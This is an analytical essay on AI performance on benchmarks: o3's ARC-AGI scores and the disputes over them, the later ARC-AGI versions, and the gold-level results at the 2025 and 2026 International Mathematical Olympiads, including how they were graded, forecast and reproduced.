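Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of OpenAI, made the fullest case against the result in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*. He accepted that the test had followed the rules, but argued that the score couldn't be compared with a human one because people don't need hundreds of practice puzzles. He also complained that OpenAI's and ARC Prize's charts made the jump look larger by leaving out the MIT team and other strong systems. He thought the most informative experiment would have been to test the same model without the ARC training.

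Mitchell also wondered how well o3 would have done without training on the puzzles. Chollet had designed them on the assumption that a solver would need little or no such training, learn each rule from a few examples, and preferably use little computation. Mitchell thought the winning entries of 2024 had already violated all three assumptions, and o3 violated at least the last one.

Rythm Garg of OpenAI replied that the company had used the same general model for all its o3 tests. He wrote that the ARC puzzles were a tiny fraction of the training data, that OpenAI hadn't tuned the finished model for them, and that the team hadn't been thinking about ARC while it trained o3. ARC Prize's rules allowed training on the public set, which exists so that solvers can learn the format and the basic notions. Each task follows its own logic, so a memorised answer doesn't help with a new one. But ARC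 Prize also said that it hadn't tested a version of o3 without the ARC training and didn't know how much of the score came from that training. According to Marcus, Chollet agreed publicly that such a test would have been best.

The objection matters little for o3's lead over the specialised systems, because their builders had usually trained them far more heavily for these puzzles. One collection available to those builders held 400,000 additional ARC-like tasks. The objection matters more for the comparison with people, and somewhat for the comparison with GPT-4o.

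Mikel Bober-Irizar, who analysed the puzzles that o3 failed, found that language models do much worse as the grids get larger, while people hardly notice the difference. When he enlarged the puzzles without changing their solutions, o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, solved 80% fewer of them. He concluded that o3 was the first model able to handle grids of the usual size reliably. Earlier models may therefore have failed many puzzles because they misread the grid, even where they could have worked out the rule. If so, part of the jump in scores came from o3's ability to read the grids reliably, and GPT-4o's score of 5% understated how well it could reason.

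### The released model

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and ARC Prize tested it again. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) describes the released o3 as a different model from the December version, tuned for everyday use. It accepted images as well as text and had less computation available for each answer. OpenAI also hadn't trained it directly on ARC-AGI, though its training data probably included some of the puzzles from the internet.

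o3 scored 41% on the semi-private tasks at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At medium, it returned no answer for seven tasks, which ARC Prize marked wrong. At the high setting, it answered only 37 of the 100 tasks before the runs timed out. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize did not count this as a score because o3 tended to finish the easier tasks first.

Marcus (2025), in *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate*, took the timeouts and lower scores as a failure to reproduce the December result. He suggested that, if the measures were the same, the released model might even be worse than the MIT team's system, which he put at 61%. The measures seem to have differed, because 61% is close to the MIT team's score on the public tasks, whereas ARC Prize had tested o3 on the semi-private tasks, where the MIT team scored 47.5%.

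ARC Prize later obtained a complete score at the high setting, which *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* gives as 60.8%, at $0.50 per task. As ARC Prize had warned, this is well below the 82% on the tasks that returned results first. It is also 15 points below the six-sample score from December. That drop is proportionally smaller than the one on FrontierMath, where o3 went from 25% to about 10%.

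The released model is also the closest thing to the experiment that Marcus wanted. Without direct training on the puzzles, its score was about twelve times GPT-4o's and more than three times o1-preview's. Training on 300 puzzles therefore can't account for most of o3's improvement over those models. It may account for some of the missing 15 points, but the model, the computation and the tuning all changed at once, so their effects can't be separated.

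The released o3 scored 60.8%, less than five points above the ARChitects' specialised system, and on 100 tasks that difference could easily be chance. Customers in 2025 got a general-purpose model that roughly matched the best purpose-built puzzle solvers of the previous November.

### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its grids look the same as those in the original benchmark, but a task typically combines several rules that affect one another, or requires many steps that each depend on the last. At least two ordinary people had solved each task in the test sets. In May, o3 at its medium setting scored 3.0%, and ARC Prize regards anything under 5% as little more than noise. This was strong evidence against reading the December score as a sign of a general ability to work out new rules.

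Progress on ARC-AGI-2 was still fast. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of the 1,455 teams in the 2025 contest scored 24%. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winning NVIDIA team used a small language model with artificial training puzzles and test-time training. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5%. It took five years from the release of ARC-AGI-1 for any system to pass 85%, but only 16 months for ARC-AGI-2.

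ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, replaces the fixed grids with interactive environments, where the solver has to act to learn how each one works. The best model at launch scored 0.50%. A few weeks later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and, on the same day, 99.9% with a second harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. ARC Prize uses the lower score for comparisons with other companies' models.

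## Gold-level scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad

At the olympiad, a model has to write proofs that a human marker will accept, whereas on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-1 o3 only had to produce the right answer. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported scores of 35 out of 42, with full marks on Problems 1 to 5 and no points on Problem 6.

OpenAI announced its score first, on Saturday 19 July. In the announcement, reprinted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025), OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei wrote that the model had worked from the official problem texts under the students' rules and time limits, without tools or internet. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), a team of three had started on the project only a few months before the contest. The team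 described the model as a general-purpose reasoning model, not one built for olympiad problems. OpenAI didn't plan to release anything with this level of mathematical ability for several months.

Google DeepMind followed on Monday 21 July. It used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode that explores several possible solutions at once and can combine them before answering. The model kept to the same time limit and also used no tools. But DeepMind did more to prepare its model for this kind of contest, or at least disclosed more. Luong and Lockhart report extra training on theorem-proving data, access to a curated collection of good solutions, and general tips on olympiad problems in the model's instructions.

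Only 26 of the 630 students scored higher than the two models. On Problem 6, six students got full marks, 55 got partial marks, and the rest, about 90%, got zero.

On 28 July, the start-up Harmonic also reported that its system Aristotle, which writes proofs in Lean, had solved five problems. A computer checks Lean proofs, so they don't depend on a marker's judgment, but someone still has to confirm that the Lean version of each problem matches the official one.

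### What the models had to prove

Problem 1 shows how much finding an answer can differ from proving it. For any whole number n of 3 or more, the points (a, b) where a and b are positive whole numbers and a + b ≤ n + 1 form a triangle of dots, with six dots when n = 3. Every dot must lie on at least one of n different lines. A line is "sunny" if it isn't parallel to any side of the triangle. The problem is to find how many of the n lines can be sunny.

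With n = 3, some trial and error gives 0, 1 or 3. (The lines y = x, 2x + y = 5 and x + 2y = 5 are all sunny and cover all six dots.) It is natural to guess that the answer is the same for every larger n, and it is. At the olympiad that guess would earn almost nothing, because most of the work is in showing why nothing else is possible:

1. The edge of the triangle has 3(n − 1) dots, and a line that doesn't run along a side passes through at most two of them.
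2. If no line ran along a side, the n lines would cover at most 2n edge dots. When n is 4 or more, 3(n − 1) is larger than 2n, so at least one line must run along a side.
3. That line isn't sunny. Removing it and its dots leaves the same puzzle with n − 1 lines and the same number of sunny ones. Repeating this brings every case down to n = 3.
4. For n = 3, suppose exactly two lines are sunny. The third is parallel to a side, say the bottom row. If it isn't the bottom row itself, the two sunny lines have to cover that row's three dots, but each crosses the row only once. If it is the bottom row, three dots remain, and any two of them lie on a line parallel to a side, so each sunny line covers at most one. Either way a dot is left over.

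Putting lines back along a side extends the n = 3 solutions to every larger n, which completes the proof. Readers discussing *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, a forum post by one of the contest's markers, compared the two companies' proofs of this problem. They thought OpenAI's model took the route most people would take, while Google's took a less intuitive one that ruled out the awkward case of two sunny lines as a by-product.

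### Who marked the proofs

The IMO's markers graded DeepMind's proofs by the criteria they use for students, according to Luong and Lockhart. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed the score and said that markers had found most of the solutions easy to follow. OpenAI instead had three former IMO medallists independently grade each proof, and a score became final only when all three agreed.

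The markers' unanimous agreement protects against one careless marker, but the panel wasn't independent because they were working for the company whose result they were judging. The IMO's mark schemes are also confidential, so an outside panel can't be sure of applying the same standard. This matters most when deciding how many points an incomplete argument deserves. Here every reported score was 7 or 0, so the markers only had to decide whether each proof was complete. But the gold cutoff was 35, so losing a single point for a gap in any of the five proofs would have reduced the result to silver level.

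This was a real concern with OpenAI's proofs, which are terse and often ungrammatical. In a discussion among Lean users, Jiang's *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (2025), one participant found them unreadable and said the score depended on how charitable the grader was. Jiang, who had only skimmed some of them, found them quite clear. OpenAI published all five so its critics could check them, which probably did more for its credibility than the panel did. A reader of the coordinator's post went through Problems 1, 4 and 5 and expected both companies' answers to score 7 out of 7, although OpenAI's proof of Problem 4 spends a long time making no progress.

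Official grading may also have been less formal than it sounds. The coordinator's post describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to judge solutions on the spot. Marks are normally based on the confidential scheme, input from team leaders, and discussion among coordinators to keep marks consistent. Another volunteer marker's blog post, *IMO 2025* (2025), called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best" because consulting one or two coordinators isn't the same as going through the contest's own channels. Neither post names the company with the laptops. The criticism is hard to apply in full to DeepMind, given Dolinar's public confirmation.

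In a closing-day statement preserved in Jiang's thread, Dolinar said that the IMO couldn't validate the companies' methods, including how much computation they used, whether humans were involved, or whether the results could be reproduced. The Australian newsletter The Sizzle received the same statement when it asked the host organisation about the OpenAI controversy. Marking can therefore establish that the proofs are correct, but the public has only the two companies' word that a model produced them unaided in four and a half hours.

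The controversy was partly about timing. OpenAI announced its score within an hour of the students receiving their medals. Joseph Myers, a coordinator, wrote in Jiang's thread that the jury and coordinators generally thought this rude and that companies should wait at least a week. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said his company had waited at the IMO board's request and announced on the Monday with permission. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied, in remarks that Willison reprints, that a board member had asked his company only to wait until after the award ceremony, and that it had done so. Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI was not among the companies cooperating with the IMO. Brown said the IMO had invited OpenAI about two months earlier to a version of the contest in Lean, and that OpenAI had declined because it was working on proofs in ordinary language.

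### From Lean to ordinary language

In 2024 DeepMind had used two specialised systems, AlphaProof for writing Lean proofs and AlphaGeometry 2 for geometry. Together they solved four problems for 28 points, one below that year's gold cutoff. In Jiang's thread, Ralph Furman argued that this was in effect a gold, since any student with four full solutions would get at least one point on the other two problems. Myers disagreed, saying that partial credit on the hardest problems is difficult to get and that coordinators are good at refusing points for work that only vaguely resembles the mark scheme.

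Both language models in 2025 started from the official text, while the 2024 systems needed the problems translated into Lean by hand, which involves more than copying. Problem 1 above asks which numbers of sunny lines are possible, but a Lean theorem has to assert something definite, so the translator must decide how to include the unknown answer in the statement. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, pointed out that a company could try several translations until it found one on which its system made progress.

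In the next stage, the search for a proof, a Lean system can try huge numbers of candidate steps because the checker rejects every invalid one, so whatever passes is certain to be right. This helps explain why heavy computation is so effective for these systems. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved one problem within minutes but needed up to three days for others. A language model writing in prose has no such checker, and a false step can read as smoothly as a true one, so the model has to find and fix its own mistakes during its hours of reasoning.

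Training is harder for the same reason, since a program can't automatically reward several pages of argument the way it can a short answer. Brown contrasted olympiad proofs, which he said take experts hours to grade, with the AIME, an American contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. He said his team had found general techniques for such hard-to-verify tasks but didn't explain them. His colleague Sheryl Hsu told Scientific American that part of the work was grading outputs that aren't single answers. Late in the project, the team also let the model work for hours instead of minutes, and the gains surprised them.

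A system that writes proofs in prose must also judge whether a proof is good enough to submit, because it has no automatic checker like Lean's. OpenAI's model gave no answer to Problem 6, which Wei considered progress because language models often give a confident wrong answer when they don't have a right one.

AI systems solved one more problem than in 2024. *IMO 2025*, written by one of the markers, warns that the exam papers vary too much for an exact comparison between years, and Epoch AI judged the five solved problems no harder than ones AI systems could already solve. The method changed much more than the score. A language model did the translating, searching and checking that people and specialised software had shared a year earlier. It is less certain how far OpenAI's techniques carry over to other work. Wei said that mathematics is a good testing ground because people can agree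 on whether a proof is correct, and many other tasks don't have that advantage.

### Tao's warnings about comparing scores

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a former olympiad gold medallist, warned on Mastodon just after the contest that students who couldn't reliably reach bronze under the normal rules might reliably reach gold under looser ones. For example, the students might get several days per problem, or their leader might rewrite the problems in a more convenient form. They might use textbooks, software and the internet, work together, and be steered away from hopeless ideas. The leader might submit only the best of six solutions, or quietly withdraw the team if none was any good.

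DeepMind's 2024 result involved at least three of these changes: extra time, rewritten problems and proof software. For 2025 the companies' own accounts give this picture:

| Change to the rules | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| More than 4.5 hours per session | No | No |
| Problems rewritten beforehand | No | No |
| Tools or internet | No | No |
| Several lines of work in parallel | Not stated in the announcement | Yes |
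| Hints | None mentioned | General tips and a collection of solutions |
| Choice among several full attempts | Not stated in the announcement | Not stated; the model can combine candidate solutions |

The time limit restricts an AI system less than it seems to, because a company can run many copies of a model at once. If it runs 100 copies for one four-and-a-half-hour session, they do 450 hours of work. Tao compared heavy computation to a machine that lets students live through months while four and a half hours pass for the examiner. Neither company said how much computation it had used.

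Choosing among attempts can matter even more. If a system solves each of the first five problems in 60% of its attempts, its chance of solving all five with one attempt each is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. With four attempts at each problem, the chance rises to (1 − 0.4⁴)⁵, or about 88%, provided the system always recognises a correct proof. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* likens this practice to students working separately and then submitting only the best solution. Before the contest, Myers had proposed a rule that would allow a model many attempts but require it to choose among them without human help.

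Selective reporting has a similar effect across companies. If ten companies each entered a system with that 8% chance, there would be a 55% chance that at least one could announce a gold-level score, and the public might never hear about the others. Buzzard had worried about this in June, because nobody knew which companies would take part or which would stay silent after a poor result. In its closing statement, the IMO said only that a selection of AI companies had privately tested models on the problems, whereas students appear in the published results even if they score zero. But luck is a poor explanation for the 2025 results, because two large companies independently reached the same score.

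Tao said he wouldn't comment on self-reported results unless the company had disclosed its method before the contest, and added that his remarks weren't about any one company. His argument is strongest against ranking models by their scores, or treating 35 points from a computer cluster as equal to 35 points from a student. It doesn't affect the validity of the proofs, and most people couldn't solve an olympiad problem even with a week and a library. The conditions matter for judging a forecast if the forecast specified them, for instance by requiring the students' time limit. DeepMind's 2024 systems would not have met that condition even if they had scored one more point.

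Buzzard considered it an open question whether AI progress on school-level techniques would extend to research. He wrote that when he arrived at Cambridge with his own IMO gold medal, he could not have helped any of the research mathematicians there.

### Shanghai, July 2026

The next olympiad took place in Shanghai, with exams on 15 and 16 July 2026, according to the Australian Maths Trust's *Australia’s brightest young mathematicians compete on the world stage in Shanghai* (2026). The Chinese company Huawei then announced a perfect score of 42 for its system Celia, and Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the social network RedNote, announced the same score for its model dots-note-3.0. Seven of the 666 students also got full marks.

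Infostart's *Az AI megnyerte a matematikai diákolimpiát* (2026), a Hungarian news report, relays the companies' statements that their systems received the problems only after the students had finished and had to return solutions by a deadline. RedNote also said that nobody had intervened during the test and that the olympiad's organisers had evaluated the solutions. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* quotes the company's claim that this was the first perfect score by a large language model under the official judging process. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), a Romanian newspaper report, states as fact that the organisers graded both systems. This is plausible, since coordinators graded DeepMind's solutions in 2025, but the other two reports attribute the claim to the companies. The IMO's president publicly confirmed DeepMind's score.

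The evidence for four other models is weaker. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, reported that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and the start-up Axiom Math also scored 42. Jurnalul notes that Das organised the test himself and that AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded it. An AI grader can miss the same gap as the AI that wrote the proof, and Anthropic also made one of the models being graded.

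If the Chinese results are correct, the best AI score rose by seven points a year, from 28 in 2024 to 35 in 2025 and 42 in 2026. The cost may also have fallen. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) describes dots-note-3.0 as the lightest of three models in its family and says RedNote plans to release it openly.

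## How much of the olympiad result earlier systems could already do

Shortly before the 2025 olympiad, Greg Burnham, who writes about AI and mathematics for Epoch AI, published his forecasts for it and explained what he thought each possible result would mean. Three weeks after the contest, he argued that we had learned little from it, because earlier systems could already solve problems as hard as the five that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models had solved.

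### What Burnham had forecast

Burnham made separate forecasts for formal-proof systems and language models. He gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, nearly all of it from the possibility that long, mechanical casework would solve the problems. He gave it only a 5% chance of impressing him with its creativity.

He expected less from language models. On the 2025 USAMO, a US contest with the same format as the IMO, the best public models could solve only Problems 1 and 4, although Google had since announced that its Deep Think mode had solved Problem 2. He gave a 60% chance that at least one language model would "get 3" olympiad problems and so earn a bronze or silver medal. He gave a 5% chance that one would produce a creative solution or solve Problem 3 or Problem 6, normally the hardest of their day.

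The 60% forecast came true if he meant at least three problems, but not if he meant exactly three, which the mention of bronze and silver suggests he did. Both companies' models solved Problem 3, which he had given a 5% chance, a surprise of 4.3 bits.

That forecast implies that Burnham gave a language model at most a 5% chance of five full solutions, since a system that solves five of the six problems must solve at least one of Problems 3 and 6. He must have thought gold somewhat more likely, because four full solutions had been enough in three of the previous ten years, but he didn't give a figure.

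### How hard the problems were

Burnham's later argument relies on difficulty ratings from *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* by Evan Chen (2025), the coach of the US team. The scale goes up in steps of 5, and a problem rated 5 is the easiest that could appear at the olympiad. Students from the ten strongest countries should comfortably solve a problem rated 15, and 25 ("medium") is the lowest rating at which members of the strongest teams might struggle. At 40 ("hard"), no country should get full marks from its whole team. At 50 ("brutal"), perhaps fewer than five students solve the problem. Chen calls the ratings his personal opinion and tells readers not to take them seriously.

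He rated the six problems of 2025 at 5, 20, 25, 15, 15 and 50. The students' results fit these ratings well, since so few of them solved Problem 6. Five of the problems had a rating of 25 or less, compared with between two and four in each of the ten previous contests. The only other year since 2000 with at least five such problems was 2001, when all six were rated 25 or less.

Earlier systems had solved harder problems than these five. In May 2025, Google announced that Deep Think had solved a USAMO problem with a difficulty rating of 30. At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40, though under looser conditions.

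The table shows how little the 2025 paper could reveal. It gives the score in each year, counting only full solutions, for a hypothetical system that solves every problem up to some rating and none above it.

| Hardest rating the system can solve | Score in 2024 | Score in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 21 | 35 |
| 30 | 21 | 35 |
| 35 | 28 | 35 |
| 40 | 35 | 35 |
| 45 | 42 | 35 |
| 50 | 42 | 42 |

In 2025, a system that could just manage medium problems and one that could solve nearly any olympiad problem would both have scored 35. The score alone gives no reason to prefer any particular difficulty limit from 25 to 45, so Burnham places the models' ability somewhere between "medium" and "brutal". Their failure on Problem 6 rules out only extremely fast progress.

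The table also shows why a medal is a poor measure of progress. A system that could solve every problem rated 25 or below, and none rated higher, would have won gold in 2025 but missed it by eight points in 2024. It would also have missed gold in each of the nine years before that. Four full solutions were enough for gold in 2015, 2017 and 2021, but the system would have had three, two and three. Gold took five in the other years, and the system would never have had more than four. DeepMind's 2024 systems solved a problem rated 40 and got silver. The 2025 gold cutoff was as high as 35 because strong students found five of the problems manageable, so it doesn't mean that gold was unusually hard to win that year.

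Burnham had called medals "a fickle metric" before the contest, partly because AI systems and students find different problems hard. This also complicates his own use of the ratings, which Chen designed for well-trained students. At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved the algebra problem rated 40, which it could work through case by case, but failed a combinatorics problem rated 35, which required some insight into its structure. A system that solves a problem rated 40 may therefore still fail one rated 15.

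### Problem 3 and the 5% forecast

Burnham's explanation for the miss is that Problem 3 was unusually easy for its position. The problem concerns functions f that turn positive whole numbers into positive whole numbers, such that f(a) divides b^a − f(b)^f(a) for all a and b. It asks for the smallest number c such that f(n) ≤ cn for every such function and every n. Because the condition holds for every a and b, a solver can learn a lot by trying particular values:

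1. Set b = a. Then f(a) divides a^a − f(a)^f(a). It also divides the second term, so it divides a^a.
2. Trying prime numbers shows that either f(n) = n for every n, in which case f(n) never exceeds n, or f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p.
3. In the second case, suppose an odd prime r divides f(n). Set a = n and b = r. Since f(r) = 1, r must divide r^n − 1, which is impossible because r divides r^n. So f(n) is a power of 2.
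4. Set b = 3. Then f(n) divides 3^n − 1, and the largest power of 2 that divides this number is at most 4n. So f(n) ≤ 4n.
5. There is a function for which f(n) = 4n for some n, so c = 4.

The models' proofs followed essentially the route described above, as people's proofs do. Burnham saw nothing in the models' proofs that required creativity, and language models had been good for a while at problems like this, where the next step is obvious.

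Whether this excuses the forecast depends on how likely an easy problem was. Chen's ratings suggest a chance of about 12%, since Problem 3 or Problem 6 was rated 25 or less in three of the 25 years from 2000 to 2024. If Burnham's 5% came entirely from that possibility, he was giving a language model about a 42% chance of solving such a problem, since 0.12 × 0.42 is about 0.05. This seems slightly pessimistic, given that Deep Think had recently solved a problem rated 30. If problems rated 30 also count as easy, the share rises to six years in 25, or 24%, and the implied chance of solving one falls to about 21%, which is harder to defend.

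On the first calculation, the problem being easy accounts for about 3.1 of the 4.3 bits of surprise, and the model solving it accounts for only 1.2. This supports the explanation, but the forecast was still wrong, because Burnham had chosen a position on the paper as his test, and anyone could have looked up how often an easy problem appeared there. If he had instead given a 5% chance to a language model solving a problem rated 40 or more, that event would not have happened.

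He had also written before the contest that a language model's solution to Problem 3 or 6 would at least be a leap forward in proof writing, because he expected those proofs to be long. Afterwards he called the five solutions incremental progress. That change is reasonable now that he has seen the problem, but the result still met one of his own criteria for a significant advance.

### What public models scored

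The best evidence on what earlier language models could do comes from MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT that tests models on new contests as soon as the problems come out. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reports that each model wrote 32 proofs for a problem, compared them in a knockout tournament that it judged itself, and submitted the winner. It did this four times for each problem. Two human judges marked each answer independently, without knowing which model had written it, using a scheme meant to resemble the olympiad's own.

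Gemini 2.5 Pro did best among the five models available before the contest. The team later added GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August. The table gives average points out of 7, with the companies' experimental models in the last column.

| Problem | MOHS rating | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | OpenAI and DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 7 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7 |
| 3 | 25 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 7 |
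| 4 | 15 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 7 |
| 5 | 15 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 7 |
| 6 | 50 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Total | | 13.3 | 16.0 | 35 |

A bronze medal took 19 points. Even the score of 13.3 points depended heavily on the tournament used to select proofs. One judge looked through some of the unselected proofs and estimated that without selection the models would have scored less than about four points, or 10% of the total.

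Burnham thought these results supported his view. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a public model, sometimes solved Problem 3, the hardest of the five. It also earned substantial partial credit on Problems 4 and 5, where MathArena considered the remaining faults relatively minor. On those three problems, the experimental models mostly had to do the same work more reliably.

No model from before the contest averaged more than 1.1 points on Problem 1 or 0.3 on Problem 2, even with 32 proofs to choose from. People found Problem 1 the easiest on the paper. Chen's solution reduces the triangle of dots to a smaller one in a single sentence, while the experimental models needed paragraphs of algebra. Burnham guesses that they can't picture the triangle and needed more thinking time to find a way around this. On Problem 2, a geometry problem, they worked through laborious calculations. Before the contest, Burnham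 had suspected that language models weren't yet ready to do this for geometry problems much harder than those they had already solved.

So the public models did worst on two problems that Chen rated easier than Problem 3. Earlier systems had solved harder problems than any of these five, but that doesn't mean one of them could have solved all five. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry 2 might well have solved Problem 2, but not the other four.

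### Getting more out of Gemini 2.5 Pro

A few days after the companies' announcements, Huang and Yang (2025) claimed in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* that Gemini 2.5 Pro could do far better than MathArena had found. They used scaffolding, software that calls a model repeatedly and feeds its earlier output back to it, and didn't retrain the model.

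Their procedure has five main steps:

1. The model writes a first proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro could spend at most 32,768 tokens on reasoning, and it nearly always used them all. Most of the first drafts that Huang and Yang looked at were poor.
2. The model reviews and improves its draft, with a new allowance of tokens.
3. The same model, now with instructions to act as a strict olympiad marker, lists the proof's errors and gaps.
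4. The model can check this list for false alarms. It then revises the proof and returns to step 3.
5. The software accepts a proof only if it passes the marking step five times, and gives up if serious faults keep appearing.

Gemini 2.5 Pro used this procedure to solve the same five problems as the companies' models, without tools or web search. Huang and Yang later got the same result with xAI's Grok 4 and with GPT-5. If this is right, anyone with access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before the contest had a model capable of a gold-level score, and the experimental models were less of an advance than they seemed.

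There are several reasons to be careful about that conclusion. In the first version of their paper, Huang and Yang told the model to use induction on Problem 1 and coordinates on Problem 2. They said these general hints only saved computation, and later obtained both proofs without them, using more computation. But induction is the central idea of Problem 1, so that hint gave away quite a lot. They also ran the procedure "some number of times" without saying how often it failed. This showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro could produce the five proofs, but not how likely it was to do so in a single entry. Their baseline, MathArena's 31.6%, is an average over four entries, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Huang and Yang published the proofs in full, but Epoch AI noted in August 2025 that nobody had independently verified the result and that the researchers hadn't registered their method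 beforehand.

MathArena then ran the code on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after the code's release. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% on its own and 94.5% with the scaffold. The second score would have ranked third among 434 human participants. The scaffold improves results, at least on problems where the model already gets more than half the marks.

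It did much worse on harder problems. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind benchmark whose advanced part contains 30 olympiad-style proof problems. Olympiad medallists wrote 18 of them specially for the benchmark. Human experts marked the answers, and the scores on these 18 new problems were as follows.

| System | Score on the new problems | Points out of 126 |
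|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.9% | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with Huang and Yang's scaffold | 17.5% | 22 |
| Public version of Deep Think | 31.7% | 40 |
| DeepMind's olympiad model | 61.1% | 77 |

The scaffold gained two points, while the olympiad model gained 57. On the six problems of the 2025 USAMO, the scaffold had raised the score from 33.3% to 52.4%. Repeated marking and revision may help when a draft is nearly right but do little when the model hasn't found the main idea. These scores are strong evidence that DeepMind's olympiad model was more than Gemini 2.5 Pro with more careful checking. They don't prove that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability, because a better scaffold might have got more out of it.

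DeepMind created this benchmark and used it while building the olympiad model. The company tested 170 internal systems on the advanced problems, so it could have favoured versions that happened to do well on them. Such selection may have inflated the 61.1%, though it would have to explain a very large gap.

The benchmark is also a better guide than the contest to how hard a problem the olympiad model could solve. The 18 new problems make up three olympiad papers. If each paper has the usual two easy, two medium and two hard problems, a system could get 84 points from the easy and medium problems alone. The model's 77 points therefore fit Burnham's lower limit of "medium".

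It scored 76.2%, or 32 of 42 points, on a reworded version of the 2024 olympiad, which suggests it could solve harder problems. Only three of the 2024 problems, worth 21 points in total, had a difficulty rating of 25 or less. If the rewording didn't change the difficulty, the model earned at least 11 points on problems rated 35, 40 and 45. Solutions to the original problems had been online for a year, so the model may have learned from them. But other models could have too, and none scored more than 40.5%.

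The public version of Deep Think, which is weaker than the olympiad model, doesn't seem to have this ability. Epoch AI gave it two of the 2024 problems, rated 35 and 40, and it failed both in all ten attempts. AlphaProof had solved the second a year earlier.

### One submission per problem

Burnham considers the gold-level scores a real achievement, but one of reliability. The companies' models submitted one proof for each problem, and all five proofs were free of logical gaps. To have an even chance of doing that, a system needs to succeed about 87% of the time on each problem, since 0.87⁵ is about one half. In MathArena's tests, the public models fell far short of that rate.

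On proofs, reliability is hard to separate from ability. If a model writes one correct proof among 32 but can't pick it out, only a user who can already judge olympiad proofs can find it. One of MathArena's judges noticed that some unselected proofs seemed more coherent than the selected ones but contained more factual errors. Burnham thinks this kind of reliability could matter well beyond mathematics, in fields where experts can recognise good work but no program can check it.

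Alexander Wei of OpenAI made a larger claim in the announcement, which *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reprints. He compared benchmarks by how long their problems take top human solvers, and estimated that AI had progressed from problems that take about a minute, through ten-minute contest questions, to olympiad problems that take about 100 minutes. But the 100-minute figure is for olympiad problems in general, and the 2025 models solved the five easiest problems in an unusually easy set, so his comparison has the same weakness as the medal.

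GPT-5 sometimes solved Problem 1 in August 2025, but seven months later several public models still scored far below DeepMind's July 2025 model on the company's advanced benchmark. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) lists the expert-marked scores as of 9 March 2026: 65.7% for DeepMind's model, 35.7% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, 30.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28.6% for GPT-5 Pro. DeepSeek-Math-V2, an openly available model built for mathematics by the Chinese company DeepSeek, came much closer, with 61.9%.

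## What benchmark authors and mathematicians had said

Burnham gave probabilities for named events. The mathematicians who wrote, reviewed or commented on these tests mostly described how hard the problems were, and readers later treated some of those remarks as forecasts. The best-known of these is a sentence by Terence Tao about FrontierMath.

### Which problems Tao meant

Before Epoch AI launched FrontierMath on 8 November 2024, it showed some of the problems to Tao and Timothy Gowers, both winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The day OpenAI announced o3, the Obsolete Newsletter quoted Tao's prediction about the problems: "I think they will resist AIs for several years at least." o3 had scored 25% six weeks after FrontierMath's launch, and people often conclude that Tao's prediction failed within that time.

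But Tao was talking only about the hardest problems. The newsletter applies his remark to those, and Wolf (2025), in a short article on the benchmark, applies it to Tier 3. Epoch AI's launch announcement, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), supports this reading by introducing both men's comments as impressions of "some of the research-level problems". Tier 3 makes up about a quarter of Tiers 1 to 3, so a model could in principle score about 75% without solving any problem of the kind Tao had in mind.

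The misreading is easy to understand. The announcement doesn't divide the problems into tiers, and it describes them in general as taking specialists hours or days. It also omits Tao's sentence about several years, which the newsletter joins to "extremely challenging" with an ellipsis, and quotes a different part of his comment. There he says that in the near term, without a real expert in the area, the only way to solve these problems is for someone like a graduate student in a related field to work on them, perhaps with a modern AI and algebra software. So he expected AI to help, but alongside a person. Epoch AI was launching a test meant to be extremely hard, so it had reason to choose comments that stressed the difficulty.

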